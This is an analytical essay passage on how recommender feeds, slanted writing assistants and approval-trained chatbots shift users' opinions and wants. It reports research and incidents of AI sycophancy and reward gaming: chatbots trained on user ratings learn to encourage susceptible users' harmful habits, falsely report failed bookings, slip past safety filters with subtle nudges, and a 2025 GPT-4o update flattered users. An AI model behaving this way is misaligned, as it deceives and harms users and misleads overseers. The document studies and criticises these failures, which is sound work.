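None of these objectives separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gradually changed his taste would be helping him. A penalty on shifting taste would discourage the app from doing this, and an objective that ignores any effect that comes through changes in his taste would give it no reason to try.

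Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender has to learn its users' meta-preferences. Some of these are about the tastes people already have, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. Others are about the tastes they would like to have in future, or the ways they are willing to change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste through reading and practice but object to acquiring it because an app kept withholding the alternatives. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict its effect on someone could ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

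Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do while it pursues a person's well-being. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and values. One limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict that the system may cause between these layers over time. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person would not much regret how things went, judging by the preferences he ends up with. Their paper sketches the problem and leaves open how to measure conflict or regret. It also separates the software's choices from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames options. People and institutions control that design, so a company can't blame the learning software for a screen its own designers laid out.

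But a system can also shape meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin admit. A recommender that needs permission to change someone's taste could first make him more willing to give it. Reflective endorsement is vulnerable to this because it relies on the preferences a person has at the end. If the video app changes the interview fan thoroughly enough, he will look back without regret. Inner coherence could fail similarly, because an app can end the conflict between a man's love of pranks and his wish to be a serious person by weakening the wish. Enoch's case of the wife who goes hungry, and approves of doing so, raises the same difficulty.

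Meta-preferences are still worth consulting if the system can't raise its score by changing them. The company could ask people early on how they would like their tastes to develop, and leave the answers out of the score so that more permissive answers don't increase it. It would have to ask again from time to time, because people are entitled to change their minds, preferably after a few weeks away from the app rather than in the middle of a session. The app might still influence the answers by accident. This also wouldn't help people if an earlier app or an unjust upbringing had already shaped their meta-preferences.

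## A feed and a slanted writing assistant, tested on people

In a simulation, users' tastes change because a programmer wrote a rule that changes them. To learn whether software changes real people, researchers have to randomly assign some of them to use it and compare them with the others. They have done this with social media feeds and with writing assistants. A feed ranks posts to raise engagement, possibly without anyone having chosen what its users should come to believe. Researchers told the writing assistants to argue for a chosen side, but nobody tuned them on how users reacted. Most of these experiments measured attitudes or clicks rather than wants, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference shifts.

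### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered a survey about their politics.

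About three-quarters of them had already been using the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers could therefore study the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed (1,206, including those who stayed on it) and switching it off for people who had been using the ranked feed (3,759).

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved answers about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About a quarter of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with a fifth of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4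 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely, while posts by news organizations were 58% less likely.

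These results don't show that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes, which is expected if the software ranks for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues warn that such effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The shift in opinion could be a side effect of ranking for engagement. To find out whether it was instead a means of increasing engagement, someone would have to give X's algorithm the same retraining test that was used on a simulated recommender. In both cases, managers who know of these results and leave the ranking unchanged can't claim they were unaware of the risk.

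### Switching the algorithm off

People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one ended up with much the same political views as those who stayed. This agrees with an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, which gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. These users engaged less and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers measured polarization at points between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

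Ranking may still have a political effect, because the Meta experiment only took the algorithm away from people who had long been using it. The X experiment suggests that this might do little because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. Among the 2,387 participants whose accounts Gauthier and colleagues could check, those who had newly switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it.

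This complicates the remedy of restoring a chronological feed, which was also meant to serve as Elster's test of whether users had adapted to its absence. Restoring the feed on X would not recreate the old circumstances, because users would still follow accounts the algorithm had recommended. A user who returned to it and felt no different might have learned something, or she might be reading the same activists in a different order. The company would also have to show her which accounts she had found through its recommendations, so that she could decide whether to keep them.

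Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm has persistent effects, but they didn't survey anyone again after the seven weeks. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The algorithm may also never have influenced the long-time users.

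Gauthier and colleagues mention two other kinds of experiment that make it harder to believe that feeds are politically harmless. When researchers had people leave Facebook altogether in 2018, which cut them off from the accounts as well as the ranking, polarization fell. When another team moved posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed, users' feelings towards the parties changed. Like the designer of a slanted writing assistant, that team chose what to promote.

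### What people engage with and what they say they want

Knowing that a feed changes people's opinions doesn't tell us whether it gives them what they want. Milli and colleagues studied the second question in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

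Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but that extra time isn't proof that users wanted these political tweets, given how they rated them.

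In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2025) describes this as a failure to serve people's meta-preferences, which he calls second-order desires. He blames recommenders' reliance on uninformative signals such as clicks. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) complain more broadly that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related.

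A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how the gap arises. It surveyed 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

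People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they sometimes replied to argue. X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. An algorithm tuned this way could learn to show people posts they detest because they can't resist answering them. But replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement Epstein and colleagues recorded, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

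The man who replies to posts he detests has not come to like them. Both studies compare what people engage with and what they value at a single point in time, so they can show that engagement is a poor measure of what people want, but not that the feed has changed what they want.

The results do support changing the objective. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, which reduced anger and partisanship compared with the engagement ranking. But hostility fell mainly because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more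 from their own side.

### An assistant that takes a side

With a slanted writing assistant, we know which attitude the designer wants users to adopt. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which they could accept word by word. For one group, a hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad. The model's suggestions tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction before the latest sentence.

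The task took about six minutes on average. In a survey in the same session, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant produced a shift of 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain what people wrote. They composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who took four to six minutes over their posts wrote more in line with the assistant than the unaided group did.

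Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed with it. Most participants also did not think that the assistant had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic, on which few people have entrenched views, and asked participants for their earlier opinions only after they had written their posts. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and those whose assistant favoured it ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided.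 The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, moved less.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not. About three-quarters of people who had used an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

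The researchers made their assistants strongly one-sided and measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so the results don't establish that a few minutes with an assistant changes opinions more than seven weeks on X. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

Responsibility is easier to assign here than with the feed. If a company gave its assistant such an instruction and hid it from users, whoever approved the instruction would be trying to influence them covertly, and the obvious remedy would be to delete the instruction. But a model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone choosing it. Users' opinions might move just as far, but this wouldn't be manipulation on the account by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, which requires the slant to be there because of its effect on users. The company would still have a duty to look for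 such a slant.

### Attitudes and wants

Some of the attitudes in these experiments are close to wants. Someone who decides that the death penalty should be illegal presumably wants her state to abolish it, and participants in the X experiment ranked the policies they wanted politicians to prioritize. But the researchers did not ask whether people had come to want different things for themselves, like the woman with the music app who lost her taste for long albums.

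The accounts that people followed on X are the best evidence of a change in taste. Following an account is more deliberate than clicking on a post, and it amounts to a request for more. But someone who started following conservative activists may have always liked such accounts and not known that these ones existed. In that case the algorithm changed her options, or at least her knowledge of them, but not her taste. Researchers could distinguish a change in taste from a change in options by offering people from both feeds the same list of unfamiliar accounts. If those from the ranked feed chose more conservative activists, their taste would have changed.

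Random assignment helps with the problem of the baseline because it provides a comparison group. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues had to stipulate what users would have wanted without the recommender. However, Milli and colleagues point out that people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, so even a comparison group's chronological feed partly reflects earlier ranking. The assistant experiments have a cleaner comparison group, but its members wrote unaided, so the experiments don't show how a slanted assistant compares with a balanced one.

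To measure a preference shift, researchers would have to ask people at the start what they want from a feed and how they would be willing to change. They would then let each person choose from a fixed selection of posts at the end, and again some weeks after leaving the feed. Researchers could apply Elster's test to each person, because they would know whose choices had changed and whose had changed back.

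### Warning people

In the experiment on the death penalty and the other topics, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, even though telling people about an influence seems the natural remedy if the trouble is that they don't notice it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the early warning to work, since similar messages have helped people resist misinformation.

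Warnings have worked better against a chatbot that argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to correct it. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.93 points (23% less) among people who had read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and by 0.86 points (28% less) when the message also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. A vaguer notice, which mentioned bias without saying whom it favoured, reduced persuasion significantly less than either warning.

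People may find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than a suggestion for finishing their own sentence. The messages also differed, and the words "biased against your party" give a partisan a reason to argue back. People who read the strongest warning wrote longer and more argumentative replies.

The chatbot was defending positions that most academic economists accept, and it had instructions to be truthful, so the warning made people more resistant to what was probably good advice. A useful disclosure would help people discount slanted arguments while still accepting sound ones, and a smaller average shift doesn't show that the disclosure did this.

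### Keeping the view after learning about the slant

Suppose a woman writes, with help from a slanted assistant, that the death penalty should be illegal. She later learns that the assistant's suggestions were biased, and she still thinks it should be illegal. Her view may therefore seem to pass Colburn's test for covert explanations, and she may seem to hold it now for her own reasons.

But learning about the software may not have taught her anything about herself. Most participants thought the assistant had not influenced them, and someone who believes this can accept that the suggestions were biased and still see no reason to reconsider. Like the Pongo Peach customer, she can agree with a general notice without applying it to herself.

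Telling her anything more specific is difficult. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 45 in every 100 people with the favourable assistant approved of social media, and about 35 would probably have done so anyway. Nobody can identify the extra ten, so a notice telling all 45 that software had changed their minds would be false for most of them. Researchers who recorded people's opinions in advance can be more specific. They can show the woman that she was unsure a few weeks earlier and that the opinions of people who wrote unaided had not changed on average.

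If she sees this and still opposes the death penalty, she may have good reasons. One suggestion in the experiment argued that executions violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. She might find that convincing, and as Bruckner would point out, an argument can justify her view however she came across it. But the arguments can't fully explain the shift in people's views, because people who read them as a list shifted less than people who saw them while writing with the assistant.

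Williams-Ceci mentions several possible explanations, which the experiments weren't designed to tell apart. People may infer what they believe from what they have written. If so, learning that software had steered their words ought to weaken the inference. They may instead change their opinion because they are uncomfortable having argued for something they doubted, which is close to what the fox did. Someone who did this could respond to a warning by thinking up more reasons for the new view, without noticing that the discomfort was still sustaining it. Or writing may simply make one side's arguments easier to remember, in which case the other side's arguments would help more than a warning.

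So keeping a view after a general warning is weak evidence that it is one's own. The evidence would be stronger if she had seen how her opinion moved, worked through the opposing case with equal help, and still held the view a month later. There would then be little reason to call the view defective, though that would not excuse whoever slanted the assistant.

### Notices that manipulate

Companies also choose how to disclose, and may do so in their own interest. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) discusses the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge borrowers. The public can find out which kinds of behaviour it rewards, such as paying bills on time. Another scholar, Wang, had argued that this kind of transparency is manipulative because people who learn the rules come to see them as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair.

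Klenk agrees that transparency can manipulate but disagrees with Wang's explanation. He argues that if the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone published the rules, and keeping them secret would hardly be an improvement. On his indifference view, whether a company manipulates people depends on why it chose a particular way of informing them. A company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating people if it made the video to win their favour, but not if it did so because videos help them understand the algorithm.

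Suppose the maker of a writing assistant tests ten versions of a notice about bias and keeps the one that leads the fewest people to turn off the suggestions. Every word of the notice may be true, but the maker chose it because it keeps people writing with the assistant, much as a feed selects posts that keep people scrolling.

Under the indifference view, a clear and accurate notice is also objectionable if a company's lawyers picked it only to satisfy a regulator. For the user, that notice is as good as an identical one written out of concern for her. A regulator would therefore do better to judge a notice by its effects than by the company's motives. It could require the company to show the notice to a random half of users and measure whether their opinions shift less than other users' do, or whether they can at least say which way the assistant leans.

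Klenk also objects to treating manipulation as essentially hidden because this implies that victims can undo it by becoming aware of it. Countermeasures will then tend to focus on educating victims when they should focus on disciplining manipulators. The experiments on writing assistants strengthen his case, because the opinions of people who knew about the bias shifted as much as those of people who didn't. A company that had slanted its assistant could not defend itself by pointing to a warning on the screen.

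Disclosure has similar limits for feeds. X had published its source code a few months before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, and the ranked feed still shifted opinions. Few users had probably read the code, and reading it would not have shown them which of the accounts they followed they had found through the algorithm. Brown argues for recommenders that people can control as well as understand, which would let the man who keeps answering posts he detests ask for fewer of them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the assistant experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. That is a sensible habit for a writer, but as a policy it would leave users to protect themselves from a slant that the company could remove.

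## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Researchers told the slanted writing assistants which side to take. A chatbot can come to influence people without such an instruction if its developer rewards it for answers that users like. Suppose a woman asks whether to quit her job and gives a thumbs-up to a reply that calls her brave. Training on her rating makes similar replies more likely, whether or not quitting is wise.

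### How a thumbs-up changes a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Its engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, then fine-tune it on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Training combines these signals by weight, so giving one more weight reduces the influence of the others.

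Developers have mostly relied on ratings from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that interest in users' own ratings is growing because they cost nothing and help a company personalize its product and keep people using it. But users are easier to exploit than annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average, whereas it has a good deal of information about a user who has just described her problems.

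Users don't always approve of the answers that serve them best. They like to hear that they are right, and they rate an answer before they see its consequences. They also can't see everything the software did, such as a booking that failed in the background. Developers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting evaluators' quirks to make answers look better without improving them.

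Training a chatbot on users' approval could harm a few people while most get good advice. Suppose users ask a chatbot about their gambling and rate its reply out of ten.

| | Honest advice | Encouragement to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 8 | 2 |
| Susceptible users (2%) | 5 | 9 |

Honest advice for everyone gets an average rating of 7.94, and encouragement for everyone gets 2.14, so a chatbot that can't tell the two groups apart does best by being honest. If it can tell them apart, it can get 8.02 by encouraging only the susceptible users. A manager could easily overlook the 0.08 rise in the average, but ratings from susceptible users rise by four points out of ten.

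### Simulated users and a susceptible 2%

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce this strategy. Experiments on real users would have been costly and ethically questionable, so they had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, retrained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version. The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

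| Setting | What the simulated users brought | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit they wanted to continue | Encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool always failed to get | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Omit the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
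| Politics | A question that revealed their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory closely. Google's Gemma-2 models showed similar changes, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

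At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers. Since that is unrealistic for therapy, the researchers then mixed users who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits with users who didn't, and gave the chatbot descriptions that hinted at who was gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

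The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even without the hint about gullibility. In a variation with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another variation, both kinds of user began with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others, because it sometimes mistook them for susceptible users.

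The colour experiment works much like the retraining test for recommenders. Liking red has nothing to do with whether someone should gamble, so the chatbot's advice changed with the colour only because colour predicted approval. This is good evidence of intent, in the technical sense, to gain approval. The chatbot's written reasoning is weaker evidence of its aim. When the researchers asked it to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but they warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

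These experiments do not show how often real chatbots behave this way. The researchers made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice setting they arranged for users who took the risk to enjoy it. They showed that training can teach a chatbot to target users who reward harmful answers, if those users are identifiable. A short horizon might prevent this behavior in a recommender, but it would not have done so here, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and encouragement earned approval at once.

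### Fixes that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests. Those tests were missing the problem even before the safety examples were added. Chatbots trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change.

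The researchers also had a second model review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering led the chatbot to stop reporting bookings it hadn't made and instead steer people away from booking at all. The reviewing model had access to the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. It still let many of these nudges through, perhaps because a remark about bad weather in New York looks like ordinary advice.

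Filtering leaves the objective unchanged, so training still rewards the chatbot for whatever wins approval and gets past the filter. For bookings, it would be better to ask for the rating after the user knows whether she has a ticket. Delaying the rating would not help the pharmacist much, since she might keep approving of the advice until someone checked the inventory.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder form of this behaviour reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

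OpenAI gave a second, more specific account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

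Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and its users' approval, and it released the update, which it now says was the wrong decision.

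The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Elster's puzzle about satisfied wants applies here too.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for roughly five days. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also promised a trial phase for volunteers, clearer announcements of small updates and a choice of default personalities.

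OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should catch cases where a user is pleased with a response today but regrets it next month. But rewarding software for satisfaction over a longer period also increases the reward it can get by changing people, and someone who has come to depend on praise might report being satisfied for years.

### What flattery does to people

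The Williams experiments used simulated users, and OpenAI published no measurements of how its update affected people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some evidence from real people. It reports two preregistered experiments, with a total of 1,604 participants, on how people judge their personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Friendly phrases such as "I'm here for you" affected how people saw the chatbot but not how they judged the conflict, so making a chatbot sound colder wouldn't solve the problem.

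People can choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies. In one, 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without labels and in random order. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They liked it for making them feel understood, not for giving better advice. Another study followed people over time and compared users of each chatbot with a group who used none. People who used the flattering chatbot came to find conversations with other people more effortful and less satisfying.

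*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a man is trying to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. He thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or any number. He mentions the first idea to a chatbot, which gives him three even numbers as examples. If he assumes that the chatbot picked them at random from all the numbers the rule allows, he will reason that three even numbers would turn up only one time in eight if any number were allowed. His confidence in the even-number rule then rises from 50% to 89%. But the chatbot would have given him even numbers whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either rule.

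In an experiment on this kind of task, 105 people worked with an ordinary GPT model that was not instructed to flatter them. Their confidence rose an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect is small, and the task was a number puzzle in which nobody's pride was at stake. Other participants saw random examples that fitted the true rule, and so encountered numbers they hadn't expected.

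The man with the even numbers is a difficult case for the intention-free account by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, which counts an influence as manipulative only if it tends to bypass people's reason. He reasons soundly and is mistaken only about how the chatbot chose its examples. Klenk's indifference account fits his case better, since the chatbot offered those numbers because they matched his guess, not because they were evidence for it.

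### Beliefs and wants

Most of this evidence concerns beliefs, but wants often depend on them. A woman who decides, after talking to a chatbot, that she did nothing wrong in a quarrel with her sister will probably not want to apologize. The wish may come back once she hears her sister's side. Her reluctance may also have a covert explanation in Colburn's sense, if she thinks the chatbot agreed with her because she was right. If she learned that it would have agreed with her sister too, she could no longer rely on its support. She can find this out by describing the quarrel to the chatbot from her sister's point of view.

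Williams and colleagues call their chatbot's behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values, and they don't claim that the chatbot changed what users wanted. The pharmacist already wanted to gamble, and the chatbot won her approval by giving her permission. The advice setting comes closer to a change in wants, because those users hadn't made up their minds about smoking.

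Wanting to return to a chatbot may not be a new kind of want. People may always have liked feeling understood and found another place to get it. Users' growing dissatisfaction with human conversation is better evidence of a preference shift, because the study could compare them with people who used no chatbot. This dissatisfaction doesn't look like an adaptive preference, at least at first, since users' friends are as available as ever. That could change if users see their friends less and the friends drift away, which is a greater danger with companion apps.

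### Choosing the reward and foreseeing the risk

Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone there wanted ChatGPT to encourage rash decisions. But its staff chose the reward signals, and someone decided to release the update. They also had reason to expect trouble. The company admits it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, introduced rules for its models that discouraged sycophancy and included one against steering users with an agenda. Researchers had been documenting sycophantic language models since 2022, and Williams and colleagues had warned specifically about thumbs-up ratings five months before the update.

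On Baron's account, a manipulator aims to get something from people and is reckless about how. OpenAI certainly wanted users to like the new model. It is less clear whether it was reckless, because its staff knew of the general risk but had test results that looked good and testers who were complaining mainly about tone. Negligence seems the fairer charge. Waiting would have done little harm, since the company already had a working version and went back to it within days. The quick reversal counts in its favour, but it doesn't excuse having no test for a problem its staff had been discussing.

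A developer who made the same mistake today would have a weaker defence. Adding users' ratings to the objective without checking for sycophancy is now reckless, because the risk is known. Ignorance can still excuse a developer who searched properly and missed something subtle, as the reviewer in the booking experiment did. A proper search requires more than a good score on a public benchmark, which may miss targeted behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that finding such behaviour requires checking the model's answers on the kind of prompts used in training, which only the developer can do. Whether a court would find legal fault is a separate question.

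Users disagree about whom to blame for sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed discussions in which some ChatGPT users described it as a by-product of training, others as a deliberate decision to keep people engaged, and others as the fault of users themselves. The last view is partly right, since the ratings come from users. But a user who rates an answer is reacting to that answer, not asking for a chatbot that agrees with everything she says, and only the company can see the combined effect of millions of ratings.

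### The developers' written rules

Two leading developers have published rules on how their chatbots may influence people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), written for its Claude models, defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to the view that manipulation bypasses reason, but it avoids the objection about gruesome pictures on cigarette packets because it allows accurate emotional appeals.

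Anthropic treats deception separately and defines it with a kind of disclosure test. Claude deceives someone if it tries to create a false belief that the person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. This resembles the trickery view, with a condition like the one Aylsworth takes from Christman. The test gives a sensible answer for the quarrel between the sisters, since the woman would hardly agree to think that an impartial judge had backed her if she knew that the judge backed everybody.

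The test works less well for the people the simulated chatbot learned to target. The pharmacist says she just needs someone to tell her it's okay, and she might gladly consent to being reassured. Besides relying on consent, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid white lies, empty validation and vague answers meant to placate people. These rules apply whether or not flattery learned in training counts as an attempt to influence anyone.

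OpenAI's rules put more emphasis on objectives. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That treats the model as a tool that someone uses, much as Susser and colleagues do. But the document also forbids the model to pursue goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a related commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

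These rules are closer to Klenk's account and the intention-free one, because they depend on why the model gives an answer. An entirely true sales pitch would still break them if the model gave it to sell subscriptions. The weak point is the word "benefit", since somebody has to decide which hours on the site do a user good, and the chatbot may have shaped the user's own satisfaction.

OpenAI also has a rule about openness, though it concerns changes in the model's behaviour more than influence on the user. The model should be truthful and objective by default and depart from this only on explicit instructions, so that any shift remains visible. A user who wants a cheerleader can ask for one, but the model shouldn't become one because of hints in her messages. The rule would forbid a chatbot to start encouraging a gambler because she likes red. It is a practical way to consult people's meta-preferences,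 if they make the request early enough.

Both documents mainly describe how a model should behave, but a badly chosen reward signal can train a model to behave otherwise. The GPT-4o update violated rules that OpenAI had already published. The company acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with its rules, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. In March 2026 it released a set of tests that covers as many of the rules as possible with a small number of examples. A chatbot that misbehaved with only one user in fifty could pass nearly all of them. OpenAI would learn more from the tests if it asked the model each question many times, posing as different kinds of user, including some who clearly want it to say yes.

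## Companion apps: loneliness and retention together

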